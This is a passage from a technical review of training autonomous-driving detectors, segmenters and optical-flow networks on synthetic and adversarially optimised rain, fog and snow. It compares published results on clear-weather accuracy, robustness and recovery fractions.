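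An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass, while a step that includes K attack steps needs K + 1 of each. With the 20 steps of the rain attack by Zhai and colleagues, training would take 21 times as long, so a two-day run would last six weeks. With the 300 steps that Gao and colleagues used on Cityscapes, it would last more than a year and a half. If each attack step runs the detector separately for confidences and box positions, the 20-step version needs 41 passes instead of 21. These estimates exclude rendering. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that optimising snow for their animated-film test set can take several days on an A100 graphics card, and training would have to repeat this kind of optimisation on every pass through the data.

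A variant that needs less computation would store the weather found for each image and improve it by one step whenever the image comes up again, so each training step would need only two passes. For KITTI's 7,481 training images, with 79,000 rain parameters each, the stored weather would fill about 2.4 gigabytes. However, the stored weather could lag behind the network and no longer expose its current weaknesses.

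### When the weather hides the object

Training keeps the clear image's labels, but a label becomes wrong in effect when the weather completely hides its object. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which 5% of an object's light still reaches the camera. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian at 100 metres keeps 0.25% of their contrast. Even a difference of 200 brightness levels out of 255 would shrink to half a level, which rounding could erase. The detector would then be trained to predict a box around pixels that look exactly like empty fog.

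When weather completely hides a labelled object, the network can lower its loss on that image only by guessing. A detector may learn to draw boxes in empty fog, which produces false alarms, or to predict pedestrians at places such as crossings. A segmenter must guess the label of every hidden pixel. Random weather produces some of these images, but adversarial optimisation favours them because an invisible pedestrian gives a very high loss. Norm-bounded noise rarely causes this problem, since a change of 8 brightness levels leaves most objects visible.

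One remedy is to compute how much contrast each object keeps and to ignore its label below some threshold, so that neither detecting nor missing the object affects training. Hiding a pedestrian completely would then not help the attack, which would tend towards weather that leaves pedestrians barely visible. Such images are probably more useful for training. Another remedy is to limit the fog in each scene according to the distance of the furthest labelled object, though this would rule out dense fog on most streets.

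Current studies of synthetic weather differ in how they handle labelled objects that the weather hides. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) kept every bounding box unchanged, even in scenes with a visibility of 50 metres. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model to add weather to 4,247 photographs, then discarded by hand the images in which objects had disappeared or the effect looked extreme or unrealistic. This removed 30% of the foggy images, 19% of the rainy ones, 11% of the snowy ones and 3% of the night ones. Checking by hand is not feasible in a training loop that generates new weather at every step.

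### Training on known failures and on pixel noise

A brief search found no study that trains a driving detector or segmenter on re-optimised weather and reports its scores in clear weather, under the training attack, under an unseen attack and in real weather. The search was too narrow to rule one out. This section therefore gives no recovery fraction for this kind of training and relies on evidence from related methods.

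The closest method to training on optimised weather is that of Volk, Müller and colleagues, in *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*. It automatically identifies rain conditions in which a detector fails and adds synthetic rain to the training data, including darker scenes and drops on the windscreen. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2023) summarises the result as better performance on real rain. Selecting failures this way has the same goal as the inner maximisation in adversarial training, but it is fully equivalent only if the search is repeated whenever the network has learned to handle the old failures.

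Researchers have trained detectors against optimised pixel noise more directly. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) introduces Det-AdvProp, which takes one attack step on the class loss and another, separately, on the box loss:

x_cls = x + ε · sign(∂L_cls/∂x)

x_loc = x + ε · sign(∂L_loc/∂x)

Det-AdvProp then trains on whichever image gives the higher total loss, because the two attacks can conflict and neither is always the worse one. On COCO, it raised one detector's mAP by 0.4 points to 34.7, and its other AP scores by 0.3 to 0.8 points, without making the detector larger or slower. These gains are on ordinary photographs, so they show that training on mild attacks need not harm normal accuracy, but not how well the detector would resist rain.

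Stronger protection seems to have greater drawbacks. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a similar scheme that combines attacks on class and position, and reports that it raised the share of objects detected under attack by 20 to 30%. The paper also reports that robustness currently conflicts with accuracy and that generating the attacks throughout training requires a great deal of computation.

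The conflict is clearer in segmenters. The most robust of Halmosi and Jelasity's Cityscapes segmenters had a recovery fraction of only 0.13 under noise, and its mIoU on clean images was 32 points lower than that of the normally trained one. Training on optimised weather might reduce clean accuracy less, because a renderer with a few thousand parameters is more constrained than noise that can change every pixel independently, but these results don't measure that directly.

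### Random rain and random snow

Halder and colleagues fine-tuned a detector, Faster R-CNN, and a segmenter, PSPNet, on their simulated rain. Because training from scratch on rain had failed to converge, they started from networks trained on clear images and raised the rain rate in four stages: 25, 50, 75 and 100 millimetres per hour. Each stage ran for 10 epochs on 1,000 images.

On simulated rain, the detector's mAP at 100 millimetres per hour rose from 60.9% to 64.5%. At 200 millimetres per hour, a rate not used in training, it rose from 55.4% to 62.4%, so the training evidently carried over to heavier rain from the same renderer. The segmenter's score at 100 millimetres per hour rose only from 52.0% to 54.0%.

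They then tested both networks on real images from nuScenes. The table gives scores in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | Clear, before | Clear, after | Real rain, before | Real rain, after | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 19.5 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 0.16 |
| PSPNet | 40.8 | 39.0 | 18.7 | 25.6 | 0.31 |

Halder and colleagues describe these as improvements of 14.9% and 36.6%, measured relative to the low scores in rain. The recovery fractions are less impressive, since most of the loss remained. They are also rough, because part of the loss may come from the different streets in the rainy images, which training on rain could not recover. The segmenter gained more in real rain than in the simulated rain it had trained on, which is odd, but with only 25 test images per condition this could easily be chance.

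The study also lacks a control in which the networks train for the same 40 extra epochs on clear images. The detector improved slightly in clear weather, so part of its gain in rain may come simply from more training.

Of the work covered here, only Schmalfuss and colleagues tested whether training on random weather protects against optimised weather. They retrained RAFT, an optical flow network, after adding random snow to none, half or all of the frames from one version of their animated film. They then attacked each retrained network with optimised snow, rain and fog. The table shows how far, in pixels, each kind of weather changed the predicted motion, and each network's error on clear images from the film and from KITTI; lower is better for both measures.

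| Snowy frames in training | Random snow | Optimised snow | Optimised rain | Optimised fog | Film, clear | KITTI, clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 0.87 | 3.167 | 5.65 |
| Half | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 0.93 | 3.155 | 5.54 |
| All | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 1.04 | 3.384 | 5.69 |

The prediction does not change without weather, so the clear score is zero and the recovery fraction equals the share of the damage removed. Training with snow in half the frames gave a recovery fraction of 0.62 for optimised snow and 0.26 for optimised rain, but −0.07 for optimised fog, where the damage increased. Both errors fell slightly in clear weather. Training with snow in every frame gave a little more protection but raised both clear-weather errors above those of the network trained without snow.

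They find this remarkable because training on random pixel noise usually does little against optimised noise. FlowFormer, another flow network, was trained with random noise and was still among the networks that noise attacks damaged most. A plausible reason for the difference is that their optimised snow stays close to random snow, whereas optimised noise forms patterns that random noise almost never produces. Streak-by-streak rain attacks on detectors may fall between these two cases, since they can set thousands of brightness values independently.

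The experiment provides limited evidence about driving because the same renderer produced the snow for both training and the attacks, and the metric measures only how much the output changes, regardless of whether the original output was correct.

### Weather from a diffusion model

Gurbindo and colleagues tested whether a generative model can produce the weather images used for training. They used Instruct Pix2Pix, which edits a photograph according to a written instruction. For rain, they first asked the model what the scene would look like in heavy rain and then told it to add drops to the camera lens. They kept the edit strength low so that the model would be less likely to add or remove objects.

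The experiment compared training on 7,083 clear images from BDD100K with training on a set of the same size in which half the images showed synthetic fog, rain, snow or night. The tests used real images: 250 from ACDC for each adverse condition, and 250 clear ones from BDD100K. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Test images | Trained on clear images | Trained with generated weather | Recovery fraction |
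|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.635 | 0.728 | – |
| Fog | 0.429 | 0.449 | 0.10 |
| Rain | 0.348 | 0.375 | 0.09 |
| Snow | 0.413 | 0.435 | 0.10 |
| Night | 0.345 | 0.413 | 0.23 |

They conclude that the method narrowed this detector's gap between clear and bad weather, but in their scores the gap widened in all four conditions, because the clear-weather score rose by 0.093, more than any other. In fog, for example, the gap grew from 0.206 to 0.279. Strangely, replacing half the clear training images helped most on clear test images. The extra variety may have improved the detector in general, in which case the small gains in fog, rain and snow are weak evidence that it learned anything specific about weather.

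Two YOLOv10 detectors did not benefit. Their scores in bad weather fell in six of eight comparisons, mostly by about 0.01. The larger detector's AP for pedestrians fell in every kind of bad weather, including a drop from 0.222 to 0.173 at night. Both detectors were weak to begin with. The larger one had a clear-weather mAP of 0.375, while the YOLO detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained on clear BDD100K images reached 0.60 to 0.68, although on a different set of classes that left out traffic lights and signs. Gurbindo and colleagues acknowledge that their YOLO training needs further work.

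The same method performed much better in the CARLA simulator. Faster R-CNN recovered 59% of the performance it had lost in fog and 50% at night, but only 4% in rain, and its clear-weather mAP fell from 0.881 to 0.838. CARLA rendered the test weather itself, so the detector coped with weather from a source it had not trained on. But the streets, camera and objects were of the same kind in training and testing. In the real-world test, the country and camera changed along with the weather, and training on weather alone cannot prepare a detector for those other changes.

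### More synthetic fog, and more varied fog

Mohamed and Huang worked at a far larger scale, adding fog to about 270,000 clear daytime images from the Waymo Open Dataset. Their renderer, Clear2Fog, estimates a distance in metres for every pixel and applies the scattering model. They trained one detector on images with a fixed visibility of 150 metres, another on a mix of five visibility levels from 50 to 300 metres, and a third on the clear images. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN, averaged over three training runs. The 1,140 images of real fog come from a separate dataset, Seeing Through Fog.

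| Training images | Clear test | Fog at 150 m | Mixed fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.065 |
| Fog at 150 m | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.063 |
| Mixed fog | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.312 | 0.059 |

In synthetic mixed fog, the detector trained on mixed fog recovered 73% of the performance lost, and a YOLOX-S detector recovered 74%. For pedestrians alone, Faster R-CNN recovered 81%. In real fog, however, both fog-trained detectors did slightly worse than the one trained without fog.

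All three scores on real fog are very low, so fog is unlikely to be the main difficulty. Most of the loss may come from the change of camera and country, or from differences in how the two datasets draw their boxes. Scores on clear images from the same source would have shown how much of the loss fog causes. Still, if the detectors had learned something general about fog, these scores should have been somewhat higher. The mixed-fog set did worst, possibly because it includes 50-metre scenes with boxes around invisible objects. Mohamed and Huang suggest instead that the wider range of synthetic fog matches real fog less well.

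The study then used the synthetic fog only for pre-training and fine-tuned the detectors on real fog. At the usual learning rate, detectors pre-trained on Clear2Fog scored 0.245 and 0.249, below the 0.255 of a detector trained on real fog alone. With a learning rate ten times as high, they scored 0.257 and 0.261. The study's headline gain of 0.0117 comes from a detector that scored 0.267 after pre-training on an older fog dataset, Multifog KITTI. The 0.255 baseline seems to come from the usual learning rate, so the higher rate may explain part of the gain. The test set was also small, at about 170 images.

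Multifog KITTI's good result is surprising, because people judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic in 93% of 440 side-by-side comparisons. When both kinds of fog used the same depth estimates, the detectors pre-trained on them did about equally well. Fog that looks more realistic to people is therefore not necessarily better for training, and viewer ratings of optimised rain may be a poor guide to its value for training.

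### Worst-case training compared with random training

The main argument for running an attack during training is that it finds rare failures. Suppose one in a thousand random arrangements of rain streaks hides a certain pedestrian from the network. Over 100 epochs of random rain, the chance that no such arrangement appears on that image is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. An attack might find one in every epoch. But across 10,000 such images, random rain would still produce about 1,000 of these failures over the same 100 epochs, and what the network learns from one pedestrian may help it detect others.

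The optical flow results suggest that training on random snow leaves some of the rare failures, which an attack could still find. Before this training, optimised snow changed RAFT's output 2.4 times as much as random snow did. After training with snow in half the frames, it changed the output 4.1 times as much. These ratios are approximate because the two kinds of snow were tested on different frames of the film.

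Uniform fog gives the attack much less to optimise. The worst case would probably be the thickest fog allowed for almost every image, so worst-case training would become training at a single density. The Clear2Fog results suggest that would be a mistake. Training on mixed fog matched fixed-density training when tested at that fixed density, did better in mixed fog, and lost less accuracy in clear weather. Three quarters of the mixed-fog images gave about the same result as the full fixed-fog set. A worst-case version for fog should therefore draw the density at random and optimise only how the fog varies across the image.

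Starting with the worst weather could also prevent the network from learning at all, as happened when Halder and colleagues trained from scratch on rain. They increased the rain gradually instead, which suggests starting with a small set W and widening it as training proceeds.

Optimising the weather with an attack probably makes overfitting to one renderer worse, because the attack searches for whatever raises the loss. That includes the renderer's mistakes, such as snowflakes that seem to hang in front of distant cars. The network would then use capacity to learn weather that cannot occur. The large gains on synthetic fog and lack of gains on real fog show that this overfitting can be serious even without an attack.

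*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) finds that detectors with better scores on a set of synthetic corruptions also cope better with real rain, snow and fog. One way to improve those scores is to train on images repainted in other styles. This does not teach a detector the artefacts of any particular fog renderer, so a gain on synthetic fog has to come from something more general. When a detector is trained and tested on the same renderer, it may improve only because it has learned that renderer's artefacts.

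A network's accuracy loss in clear weather depends strongly on how many clear images stay in the training set. The fog-trained Waymo detectors saw no clear images from that dataset and lost 0.027 to 0.042 of their mAP. RAFT lost no accuracy when half the film frames stayed free of snow. Training on optimised noise causes large losses, which suggests that an attack may change this relationship. Weather-adversarial training would probably need a fixed share of clear images in every batch.

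Training against one kind of weather only partly protects against another. Training on snow helped RAFT with rain, which has similar small, bright, moving particles, but not with fog, which has large, soft ones. Kotyan and Vargas cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning classifiers on one type of corruption did not help with others, and training on one type of blur was not enough to prepare a network for other blurs. Worst-case training could help by choosing whichever kind of weather currently does the most damage, much as Det-AdvProp chooses between two noise attacks. But if one kind always does the most damage, the network will hardly be trained on the others.

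A fair comparison would give training on optimised weather and training on random weather the same computing time, because one training step with a 20-step attack takes as long as 21 steps on random weather. The comparison should also include a third method, which draws several random versions of the weather for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, training on the worst of five versions takes about 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. This method needs no gradients through the renderer, so it could use simulated rain that includes the veil formed by distant rain and the scene's own lighting, which the differentiable rain generators leave out.
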